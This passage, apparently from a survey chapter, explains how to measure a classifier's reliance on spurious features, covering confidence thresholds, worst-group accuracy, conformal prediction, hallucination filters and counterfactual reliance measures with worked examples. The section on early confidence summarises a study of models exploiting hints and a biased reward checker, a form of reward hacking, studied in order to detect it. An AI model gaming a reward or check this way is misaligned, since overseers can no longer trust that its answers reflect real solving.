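The simplest cut-off is a fixed threshold $\tau$, such as 0.95. If a deployed system uses the same threshold to decide which predictions to accept without review, the resulting figure describes those predictions. But a fixed threshold is a poor basis for comparing classifiers whose scores are on different scales. Temperature scaling, a common method of recalibration, divides all the $z_k$ by the same number. Dividing by 2 changes no predicted class, but it lowers the confidence of a prediction with values of 3 and 0 from 0.95 to 0.82, so the prediction no longer counts as confident.

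The alternative is to fix the coverage and take, for example, the most confident half of the predictions. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change this selection because it preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence. However, this method counts half of a classifier's predictions as confident even if its confidence never exceeds 0.6. Whether a prediction is included also depends on the other inputs in the test set. For example, adding a thousand easy photographs pushes some harder ones out of the most confident half.

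Fixing the coverage also introduces sampling error. With a threshold chosen on $m$ examples to reach a coverage of $c$, the coverage on new data will typically differ from $c$ by on the order of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, according to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). For a coverage of 50% and 400 examples, that is 2.5 percentage points. Tied scores add to the error. If a language model gives the maximum confidence for 80% of questions, no threshold can select half of the questions.

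### Accuracy among the confident predictions

A selective classifier abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy can fail to improve for groups in which a spurious correlation points to the wrong label.

They trained standard image and language networks on five datasets, then raised the threshold step by step and plotted accuracy against coverage for each group:

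| Dataset | Question | Feature correlated with the answer | Worst-group accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest tube | Rises, then falls |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
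| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or do neither to another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five. On CelebA, where the worst group tends to be blond men (1,387 of 162,770 training images), the accuracy of that group fell, so within it the more confident predictions were more often wrong. On MultiNLI, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the threshold was high enough to exclude half of all predictions, while that of the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The threshold thus reduced the error rate by more than three quarters in the second group and by less than a third in the first. (Negation is a relevant feature here, so this dataset shows overuse rather than reliance on something irrelevant.)

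In the X-ray example, doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube. Its worst group tends to be patients with fluid and no tube. The pattern matters in practice because these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

Jones and colleagues judged how unevenly abstention helps by comparing each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. If a threshold removes 80% of all errors and 40% of all correct predictions, a group that started with 60 right and 40 wrong would keep 36 right and 8 wrong under the hypothetical classifier, and its accuracy would rise from 60% to 82%. In the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than their hypothetical counterparts. Using Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence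 score instead gave similar results, slightly worse overall.

### Why a higher threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin distribution. They define a prediction's margin as its confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. Unlike the logit margin, this margin depends on the correct label. For two classes, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability $p$ of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.95 becomes about 1.5.

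At threshold $\tau$, the classifier is right on predictions with margins of at least $\tau$, wrong on those with margins of at most $-\tau$, and abstains in between. If $F(m)$ is the share of predictions with a margin of at most $m$, the accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the distribution and leaves the two tails. Their theorem covers symmetric distributions, such as the bell curve, whose left tail shrinks at a proportional rate that never slows further out. For these, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls steadily otherwise.

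For example, if a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, the classifier is right on 31% of the group without abstention. At a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, it answers for 38% of the group and is right on only 18% of those. In a group with mean +0.5, the same threshold raises accuracy from 69% to 82%. If a dataset contains both groups and the second is larger, overall accuracy rises even though accuracy in the first group falls.

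CelebA fits the theorem, since accuracy in its worst group is below 50% without abstention. Waterbirds and CheXpert-device do not meet the theorem's conditions. Accuracy in their worst groups starts above 50%, but their margin distributions are skewed towards confident errors. Jones and colleagues do not explain exactly what makes accuracy rise and then fall.

Like worst-group accuracy, a high rate of confident errors in one group is only observational evidence that a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, and mislabelled examples can distort that rate. Jones and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiNLI fell unexpectedly in two groups at very high confidence thresholds, even with a training method designed to improve worst-group performance. They inspected the 20 examples from those groups with the most confident predictions and found that 17 had the wrong label.

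### Reporting a curve

Because accuracy can rise and then fall, someone who tests only one threshold on Waterbirds could conclude either that abstention helps the worst group or that it hurts. Reliance on an irrelevant feature can also change with the threshold. Suppose that replacing the background changes 10% of classifier A's predictions at 80% coverage and 8% at 20% coverage, while for classifier B it changes 14% and 1% at the same coverage levels. A would seem to rely less on the background than B at 80% coverage, but much more at 20%.

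A single cut-off can also hide a change in the mix of inputs. For example, applying a threshold of 0.95 to the background-only classifier leaves only photographs with land backgrounds.

It is therefore better to plot reliance against coverage over the whole range and mark the deployed system's threshold. The plot should also show each group's coverage, since a group that has almost disappeared at high thresholds contributes almost nothing to the average there. The curve should stop, or have wide error bars, where few predictions remain. With 100 predictions and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is already 3 percentage points. Measuring a flip rate does not require correct labels, so mislabelled examples distort the right-hand end of the curve less than they would if it showed accuracy.

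### Separate thresholds for each group

Since one threshold affects groups so differently, an obvious remedy is to give each group its own. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested this for conformal prediction in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and aims to include the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%.

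Conformal prediction computes a score for each image in a calibration set with known labels. The score is high when the classifier rates the correct label as unlikely, and the simplest version is 1 minus the probability of that label. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$. Conformal researchers use "coverage" for the share of images whose prediction set contains the correct label. The term "label coverage" distinguishes this from the share of predictions above a confidence threshold.

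With a classifier trained in the ordinary way on CLIP's image features, label coverage on Waterbirds was 89% over all images but only 51% for waterbirds on land. This does not violate the guarantee, which applies to the average over all images.

Simple algebra explains the shortfall. Let $\pi$ be the worst group's share of the calibration data, and let $F_w(\hat{q})$ and $F_o(\hat{q})$ be the label coverage of the worst group and of all the others combined. The threshold makes the overall rate 90%, so $\pi F_w(\hat{q}) + (1-\pi)F_o(\hat{q}) = 0.9$. Subtracting $F_w(\hat{q})$ from both sides gives

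$$0.9 - F_w(\hat{q}) = (1-\pi)\,\big[F_o(\hat{q}) - F_w(\hat{q})\big]$$

Waterbirds on land made up 2.5% of the calibration data. If their label coverage is 51%, the other groups need only 91% to bring the overall rate to 90%, so a small group can fall far below the target while the rest barely exceed it. A large group can also fall short. In the CelebA experiments, the worst group made up 47.5% of the calibration data, and the shortfall came from the difference between the groups' scores.

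Computing a separate threshold for each group raised label coverage for waterbirds on land from 51% to 85%, without changing the network or its scores. The lowest of several noisy group estimates tends to fall a little below the 90% target. Across five ways of training the classifier on the same CLIP features, the worst group's label coverage varied by 36 percentage points with a shared threshold and by 2 points with separate thresholds.

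This repair does not alter the classifier's reliance on the background. Moving a duck from a lake to a forest changes the network's probabilities exactly as much as before. The sets include "waterbird" more often for ducks in forests because the threshold for that combination is more lenient, but this makes the sets less informative. In the worst group, the average set grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, so more than a quarter of the sets contained both labels.

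With separate thresholds, the background affects the result through the threshold as well as the probabilities, because the method tests each candidate label against the threshold for the group defined by that label and the background. Similarly, separate confidence thresholds for each group would change which predictions are included when averaging reliance, so the average could change even if the classifier did not. A comparison between classifiers should therefore use the same type of threshold for both, and should measure changes in the network's output separately from changes in the final decision.

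### Confident errors in language models

Filters that reject low-confidence answers are a common defence against hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such filters work when a spurious correlation supports the false answer.

Researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birthplace and employer, and trained small language models on texts about half of them. They set each attribute according to the person's surname with probability $\rho$, and otherwise drew it at random. To produce hallucinations, they changed the middle names of people in the training data to make names that were not in it, then asked the models where the people with these new names were born. They tested how well several detectors could distinguish these answers from answers about known people,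 using either word probabilities or the network's internal activations. Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but performance fell sharply as $\rho$ rose to 0.9. The same happened when they trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the invented people.

Features other than the surname can also do this. Wang and colleagues correlated the wording of the question with a person's profession, and as they strengthened the correlation, a detector based on word probabilities went from almost perfect to very poor.

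They also tested four larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on real factual questions. Since nobody can set $\rho$ for such models, they used a substitute, the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention things in the question and those that mention things in the model's answer. Stated confidence rose with this overlap, and so did the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. On the two models where they could run the full set of detectors, most detectors did barely better than guessing when the overlap was highest. For example, when asked which academic society the computer scientist Sarita Adve joined in 2020, a model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, which overlaps with "computer scientist" about eight times as much as the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, does. But overlap is only a proxy, and questions with high overlap may differ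 in other ways.

Wang and colleagues add a theorem about a simplified model of learning that also describes very wide neural networks. In one region of the input space, a spurious pattern gives the right label 99% of the time. As the training set grows, the classifier's output there approaches 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, even for inputs it has never seen, so any fixed threshold below 0.98 will eventually accept them. Most of the accepted answers are correct, because the pattern rarely fails in that region. A threshold therefore cannot distinguish a memorised fact from a guess based on a strong correlation. Telling them apart requires changing the surname and checking whether the answer changes.

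### Confidence that comes too early

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes it possible to measure how confidence develops along the way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this to detect answers that depend on a shortcut. They set up three kinds:

- **Explicit hint:** the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is the correct one.
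- **Implicit hint:** the correct answer appears as the question's index number, and the model learns during training to use it.
- **Biased reward:** during training, the program that checks the answers also accepts any multiple of 5.

In the first two settings, they counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, it was a shortcut if it passed the biased check and failed the correct one. The hint has no effect on the solution of a mathematics problem, so removing it is a test of reliance on an irrelevant feature. (A model that solves a problem only some of the time could also meet this definition by chance.)

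After each step of the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues estimated the model's confidence in its answer, then summed up the trajectory as the area under the curve. Shortcut answers tended to have high confidence from the start, while confidence in the others grew gradually. How well this separated the two depended on how they estimated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for mathematics problems:

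| Estimate of confidence | Explicit hint | Implicit hint | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Probability of replying that the answer will pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Stated confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Concentration of the probabilities for the next word | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

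A value below 0.5 means that shortcut answers had lower confidence than the other answers. Both methods that asked the model about its own answer were therefore unreliable, and stated confidence was useful only with the explicit hint. The last row shows the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, which makes the model answer immediately and measures how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible words. It did less well on programming problems, at 0.637, 0.774 and 0.773.

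Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked at early confidence without planting hints. They cut two models' reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and recorded how often an immediate answer matched the model's final one. If the rank correlation between this agreement and the position in the text was below 0.4, they classified the confidence as premature. Another language model then counted logical flaws in the reasoning:

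| Benchmark | Flaws per answer, premature confidence | Flaws per answer, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large only on the common-sense questions, where it persists among correct answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of the correct answers with premature confidence contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the other correct answers. But the size of the difference depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the count for premature confidence on CSQA from 0.47 to 0.24, while the count for the other answers stayed between 0.17 and 0.19.

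A model may also be confident early because it can answer an easy question correctly without written reasoning. Early confidence can help select answers for closer testing, but only an intervention, such as removing the hint, can show that an answer depends on an irrelevant feature.

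## Writing down the measure and working an example

Once evaluators have settled on an irrelevant feature and a confidence threshold, the measure itself takes one line. Split each input into the value of the irrelevant feature, $s$, and everything else, $r$. Write $f_k(s, r)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $\hat{y}$ for the class it predicts for the original input. Confident reliance at threshold $\tau$ is then

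$$\mathrm{CR}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \big| f_{\hat{y}}(s, r) - f_{\hat{y}}(s', r) \big| \;\Big|\; f_{\hat{y}}(s, r) \ge \tau \Big], \qquad s' \sim Q$$

where $s'$ is a new value of the irrelevant feature and $Q$ is the replacement distribution, from which the new values come. To estimate it, one takes every input whose confidence is at least $\tau$, replaces the feature, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the originally predicted class has moved. The average of these movements is the confident reliance. It is 0 if the classifier never responds to the replacement, and it cannot exceed 1.

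The parts of this working definition resemble published measures. The closest is the score for single predictions in *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026), which replaces one feature with plausible values and averages the discrepancy between the old and new outputs. Confident reliance uses the absolute difference as the discrepancy, averages over confident predictions only, and leaves the choice of $Q$ open. *UNMASK* also compares outputs in pairs but keeps the sign of the difference. It removes a cue from a text and checks whether the probability of the label associated with that cue falls. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) swaps identity words such as "gay" and "straight" and requires the output to stay within a fixed tolerance. That rule limits the largest change, whereas an average can be small even when a few changes are large.

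Scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable just because they all lie between 0 and 1. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) give the same caution about their own importance score in *MCIR*. A score of 0.3 for bird photographs and a score of 0.3 for X-rays may be based on quite different thresholds and replacement distributions.

### Two other summaries

The average movement does not show how many decisions would change, so two further figures are useful:

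- The **flip rate** is the share of confident predictions whose predicted class changes.
- The **share falling below the threshold** is the share for which the probability of the originally predicted class drops below $\tau$.

The second figure follows the original class because looking only at the new prediction's confidence would miss a change from 0.95 for "waterbird" to 0.95 for "landbird".

When $\tau$ is above 0.5, the three figures constrain one another. A flip leaves the original class with a probability of at most 0.5, so every flip also counts as a fall below the threshold and lowers that probability by at least $\tau - 0.5$. With a threshold of 0.9, a flip rate of 50% implies a confident reliance of at least 0.2.

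The ideal flip rate is 100% for edits that change the correct label, such as those in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) that make harmful examples harmless.

### An example with two features

This example uses a simplified version of Waterbirds. The label is + (waterbird) or − (landbird) with equal probability. The relevant feature $C$ is a rough reading of the bird's shape and matches the label 90% of the time. The irrelevant feature $S$ is the background and matches the label 95% of the time. $C$ and $S$ are independent given the label. The classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning it reports the true probability of each label given $C$ and $S$. The confidence threshold is 0.9.

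If both features are +, the probability of a waterbird is

$$P(+ \mid C = +, S = +) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.855}{0.86} \approx 0.994$$

The same calculation covers the other combinations:

| Features | Share of inputs | Predicted label | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $S$ agree | 86% | Their common value | 0.994 | 99.4% |
| $C$ and $S$ differ | 14% | The value of $S$ | 0.679 | 67.9% |

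Only the inputs in the first row reach the threshold. The prediction equals $S$ in both rows, so overall accuracy is 95%, the same as predicting from the background alone.

Now move a waterbird-shaped bird from water to land and change nothing else:

$$P(+ \mid C = +, S = -) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.321$$

The probability of "waterbird" has fallen by 0.673, and the classifier now predicts "landbird". For landbirds on land, the probability of "landbird" falls by the same amount, and the prediction changes to "waterbird". Confident reliance is therefore 0.673. The flip rate and the share falling below the threshold are both 100%, even though the classifier is right on 99.4% of its confident predictions.

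The three summaries do not always agree this closely. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study examples of the same form, with one stable feature and one whose correlation with the label varies. In one example, the stable feature matches the label 90% of the time, while the unstable feature matches it 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 75% in the other half. The predictor with the lowest average squared error always follows the stable feature, so changing the unstable one never flips a prediction. But its confidence, converted to a probability, is 0.97 when the features agree and 0.72 when they differ. At a threshold of 0.9, the flip rate is zero, but confident reliance is about 0.25, and changing the unstable feature moves every confident prediction below the threshold. This reliance still increased the loss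 when Kamath and colleagues reversed the unstable correlation, so that the feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The predictor's loss was 0.28, compared with 0.18 for one that ignored the feature.

### Why confidence selects inputs where the features agree

The selection is easy to see in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because evidence from features that are independent given the label adds up. $C$ contributes $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ towards the label it points to, and $S$ contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. When they agree, the total is 5.14. When they differ, $C$ cancels most of the evidence from $S$ and leaves 0.75. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, so it selects exactly the inputs on which $C$ and $S$ agree.

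As a result, the cases that would expose the reliance, where $C$ and $S$ conflict and the classifier follows the background, all go to the human reviewer. In the predictions that pass without review, $C$ and $S$ always have the same value, and $S$ matches the label 99.4% of the time rather than 95%. Someone who looked only at these predictions could not tell whether the classifier was using the bird, the background or both.

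High confidence protects predictions against some edits. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made surface changes to French inputs for language models and found that answers switched from right to wrong mostly when the top two probabilities had been close. This may be because an edit that carries little information about the label shifts the log-odds only slightly, so it mostly flips predictions that were already near the decision boundary. In the example, however, changing $S$ shifts the log-odds by 5.89, enough to move a prediction of 0.994 across the boundary. Robustness to small edits is therefore poor evidence that a classifier does not rely on a strongly correlated feature.

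### Which replacement values to use

So far the background has always changed to its opposite. One could instead draw a new background from its overall distribution, which is half water and half land, or from its distribution among birds with the same value of $C$. The draw then often returns the original value, and nothing changes:

| New value of $S$ | Flip rate | Confident reliance | Question |
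|---|---|---|---|
| Always the opposite | 100% | 0.673 | Would the prediction survive a different background? |
| Drawn from its overall distribution | 50% | 0.336 | How much would predictions change if backgrounds were assigned regardless of the bird? |
| Drawn given $C$ | 14% | 0.094 | How much do predictions vary over the backgrounds that usually accompany such a bird? |

All three rows describe the same classifier. Each figure is the effect of changing $S$ multiplied by the chance that the draw changes it, so two studies could report flip rates of 14% and 100% for the same network. When $S$ has more than two possible values, there is no single opposite, so the evaluator has to name the replacement, such as a forest.

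Researchers disagree about which distribution is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing and colleagues favour the overall distribution because it corresponds to an intervention on the classifier's input, while others prefer conditional draws because the overall distribution can produce inputs unlike any in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application, since the overall distribution describes the model and conditional draws describe the data. Confident reliance is meant to describe the classifier, so the first two rows of the table suit it better.

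Conditional draws also make confident predictions look much less dependent on the background than other predictions, although switching the background moves both equally far. In the example, the confident predictions are for inputs where $S$ has the value that usually accompanies $C$, and a conditional draw mostly returns that same value. The conditional figure is 0.094 for confident predictions and 0.579 for the rest, while always switching $S$ gives 0.673 for both. With squared differences, Wang and colleagues' score is the variance of the outputs over the replacement values plus the squared distance between the original output and the average of those outputs. The variance is 0.054 for both kinds of input, so the gap comes from the squared distance, which is 0.009 for the confident ones and 0.335 for the others.

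A conditional score can be zero for a feature that the classifier uses. Wang and colleagues list three possible reasons for a zero: the classifier ignores the feature for that input, the other features determine its value, or all its plausible values happen to give the same output. The second reason matters when irrelevant features occur together. If blue water and waves always appear together, and the evaluator replaces the colour given the waves, the colour stays blue and the output doesn't change. The evaluator can avoid this by replacing the colour and the waves together.

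### Combinations that cannot occur

Drawing from the overall distribution can create absurd inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in a medical dataset produces pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children.

A classifier must return an output even for such inputs, though its training data did little to determine that output. Hooker and Mentch illustrate this with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They trained it on 200 points with two strongly correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The forest's output followed the first feature where there were data, but depended on both features in the empty corners, where one was high and the other low. Shuffling the second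 feature moved many points into these corners, so the second feature appeared important. In a larger simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks both ranked two correlated features above three others that had exactly the same effect on the outcome, while linear models did not.

The forest does respond to the second feature in those corners, so the measurement is correct, but it is useless if no such input will ever arrive. A duck on a forest path is rare in the training data but possible, and a replacement distribution that excluded such combinations would defeat the purpose of the measurement. Evaluators should therefore exclude a combination only if it could not occur, not merely because the training set lacks it.

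In the example, $C$ and $S$ differ in 14% of inputs, so the probability of 0.321 applies to cases that occur. If they had always agreed, the Bayes-optimal probability for a conflict would be undefined. A trained network would still output a probability, but it could depend on chance details of its training. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, rules out such undefined cases by assumption, because his measure uses the true average outcome for each combination of features.

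Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs but miss some reliance. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that adds the difference between two perfectly correlated features to its prediction. The difference is always zero in the data, so it doesn't affect the model's performance until something breaks the correlation. Conditional draws preserve the correlation, so they don't reveal this reliance. König and colleagues accept that replacing a feature without regard to the others forces the model to extrapolate, but they consider the extra insight into the model's mechanism highly desirable for purposes such as safety.

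When features are strongly correlated, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting results for draws from both the overall distribution and the conditional one. If confident reliance is large with overall draws but small with conditional draws, the classifier uses the feature, but this rarely shows in the present data.

### Measures based on loss

Many published measures of reliance compare errors rather than outputs. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as a ratio:

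$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{\text{expected loss after switching the feature between random pairs of examples}}{\text{expected loss on the original examples}}$$

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means the loss doubles. Switching amounts to drawing from the overall distribution. Permutation importance, an older technique, also does this by shuffling one column of the data, and then records the rise in error.

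In the example, the prediction always equals $S$, so swapping $S$ between randomly paired examples raises the error rate from 5% to 50%, which gives a model reliance of 10. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version that swaps values only between examples whose other features match. Those swaps raise the error rate to 21.2%, a ratio of 4.2.

König and colleagues place these two versions at the ends of a scale. Their relative feature importance is the rise in expected loss when the new value comes from the feature's distribution given a chosen set of variables, $G$:

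$$\mathrm{RFI}^{G} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(S', C))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(S, C))\big], \qquad S' \sim P(S \mid G)$$

The rise in the example is 45 percentage points when $G$ is empty and 16.2 when $G = \{C\}$. The set $G$ may also contain variables that the classifier never received, such as the region where the photograph was taken. Drawing backgrounds given the region would exclude deserts from pictures taken in Norway. The same choices are available for the replacement distribution $Q$ in confident reliance.

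Unlike confident reliance, these measures cover all predictions, not just confident ones, and require correct labels. Because they use labels, their values depend on whether the irrelevant feature still predicts the label in the test data.

### When the correlation disappears

Suppose we now test the same classifier, without retraining, on birds photographed against random backgrounds, so that $S$ matches the label only half the time. $C$ and $S$ agree in 50% of inputs, and for these the classifier still reports a confidence of 0.994. But $S$ now carries no information about the label, so these predictions are right only as often as $C$ is, 90% of the time. The error rate among confident predictions has risen from 0.6% to 10%. In the other half of the inputs, the classifier's prediction follows the background rather than the bird and is right 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is 50%.

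The table adds a third case, in which the correlation reverses:

| | $S$ matches label 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| Confidence above the threshold | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Accuracy above the threshold | 99.4% | 90% | 32.1% |
| Model reliance | 10 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Flip rate, $S$ drawn given $C$ | 14% | 50% | 86% |
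| Flip rate, $S$ always switched | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Model reliance falls from 10 to 1 when the backgrounds become random, although every prediction still equals $S$. When $S$ is unrelated to the label and to $C$, switching it between examples leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the loss stays the same. König and colleagues prove this result in general. Fisher and colleagues note that values below 1, as in the last column, can arise when a model treats a feature as positively correlated with the outcome but the true correlation is negative. A loss-based measure thus describes how much the feature helps the classifier on a particular dataset. An evaluator who computed it only on the randomised photographs would wrongly conclude that the background did not affect the predictions.

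The conditional flip rate also changes from column to column, because the data determine how often a draw changes $S$. Drawing from the overall distribution gives 50% in all three columns, and always switching $S$ gives 100%. These two versions are therefore better for comparing a classifier's reliance before and after a change in the data.

Kamath and colleagues work out a similar reversal for a predictor trained on data where the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time and the unstable one 80% or 90%. The predictor follows the unstable feature, so when that feature matches the label only 10% of the time, the predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

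### Why calibration does not reveal reliance

The Bayes-optimal classifier is perfectly calibrated on the original data. So are two simpler classifiers, one using only the bird and the other only the background:

| Features used | Accuracy | Confidence | Coverage at 0.9 | Confident reliance, $S$ always switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ only | 90% | 0.9 | 100% | 0 |
| $C$ and $S$ | 95% | 0.994 or 0.679 | 86% | 0.673 |
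| $S$ only | 95% | 0.95 | 100% | 0.90 |

All three classifiers have a calibration error of zero, but their confident reliance ranges from 0 to 0.90. Calibration on the original data cannot reveal reliance because it is calculated without changing the background. Choosing the more accurate classifier would not help either, since both classifiers that use the background are more accurate than the one that ignores it. The flip rate is 100% for both classifiers in the last two rows because they make identical predictions, so it misses that the background changes the score less when the classifier also uses the bird.

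Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) trained five models on eight text-classification tasks and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. They conclude that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had the lowest calibration error of the five models, 0.11, and the highest share of shortcut predictions, 67%. But on a question-classification task, BERT had both the highest calibration error, 0.39, and the highest share of shortcut predictions, 97%. Their count of shortcuts also includes relevant words, such as "awesome" in a positive review, so it does not isolate reliance on irrelevant features. The results are better evidence that a model with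 low calibration error can still rely on shortcuts than that lower calibration error goes with more shortcut use.

Calibration becomes informative when the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, where the irrelevant feature is distributed differently. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, imagine a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be using a spurious correlation. In the bird example, a Bayes-optimal classifier for an equal mixture of the original and randomised photographs would report 0.96 whenever $C$ and $S$ agree, but the true probabilities are 99.4% for the original photographs and 90% for the randomised ones. A classifier that used only $C$ would be calibrated on both.

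Wald and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, calibration in every environment rules out reliance on spurious features. One version of the theorem concerns linear classifiers whose features follow a normal distribution given the label. If there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features, and the environments are varied enough, a classifier calibrated in all of them must give the spurious features zero weight. The environments must vary because if the background matched the label 95% of the time in both sources of photographs, the classifier that uses only the background would be calibrated in both.

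## Changing the irrelevant feature and holding the rest fixed

In the worked example, switching the background meant changing one symbol. With a real photograph or sentence, someone has to make a counterfactual edit, a version of the input in which one feature is different and everything that bears on the label is the same. The quality of this edit limits how good the estimate can be.

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for edits with a different aim. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a counterfactual explanation is a minimal edit that reverses the outcome by changing the words crucial to the classification. Because such edits are meant to reverse the outcome, counting the reversals would not measure reliance on any particular feature.

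### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept $C$, such as the presence of a car in a photograph, as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C = 1)$ means making the concept present regardless of what else is in the image. The subscript $g$ stands for the process that turns concepts into images, which could be as simple as pasting the same car onto existing photographs. The size of the effect can depend on this process.

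Without the $do$, the formula compares pictures that happen to contain cars with pictures that don't. In the two-feature bird example, this observed difference between water and land is 0.90 for the Bayes-optimal classifier, but switching the background changes the probability by only 0.673.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the gap with pictures of a single coloured bar. The label was the bar's orientation, and the colour was irrelevant but correlated with it. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could recolour each one exactly and calculate the true effect:

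| Share of red among horizontal and vertical bars | Observed difference | True effect | Estimate from two generated images | Estimate from an original and a generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the network did not use the colour. The observed difference was still 0.21, because about 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones were horizontal. In the other rows, the network did use the colour, but much less than the observed difference suggests.

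The last two columns give estimates from edits made by a generative model, which is needed when nobody can redraw the picture. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network turns a code back into an image. Both networks also receive the label and the value of the concept. For the first estimate, they drew a random code, decoded it once as a red bar and once as a green bar, and compared the classifier's outputs. For the second, they encoded a real image, decoded it with the other colour, and compared the classifier's outputs for the decoded image and the original.

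The first estimate was within 0.05 of the true effect in all four rows, while the second was far too low in three of them. However, measuring confident reliance requires something like the second estimate, because it concerns particular inputs that the classifier is confident about, and random codes do not correspond to any of those inputs.

The causal concept effect also averages signed changes. If making a bar red raised the probability of "horizontal" by 0.3 in half the images and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the effect would be zero, while the average absolute change, which confident reliance uses, would be 0.3.

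### Finding and removing patterns in text

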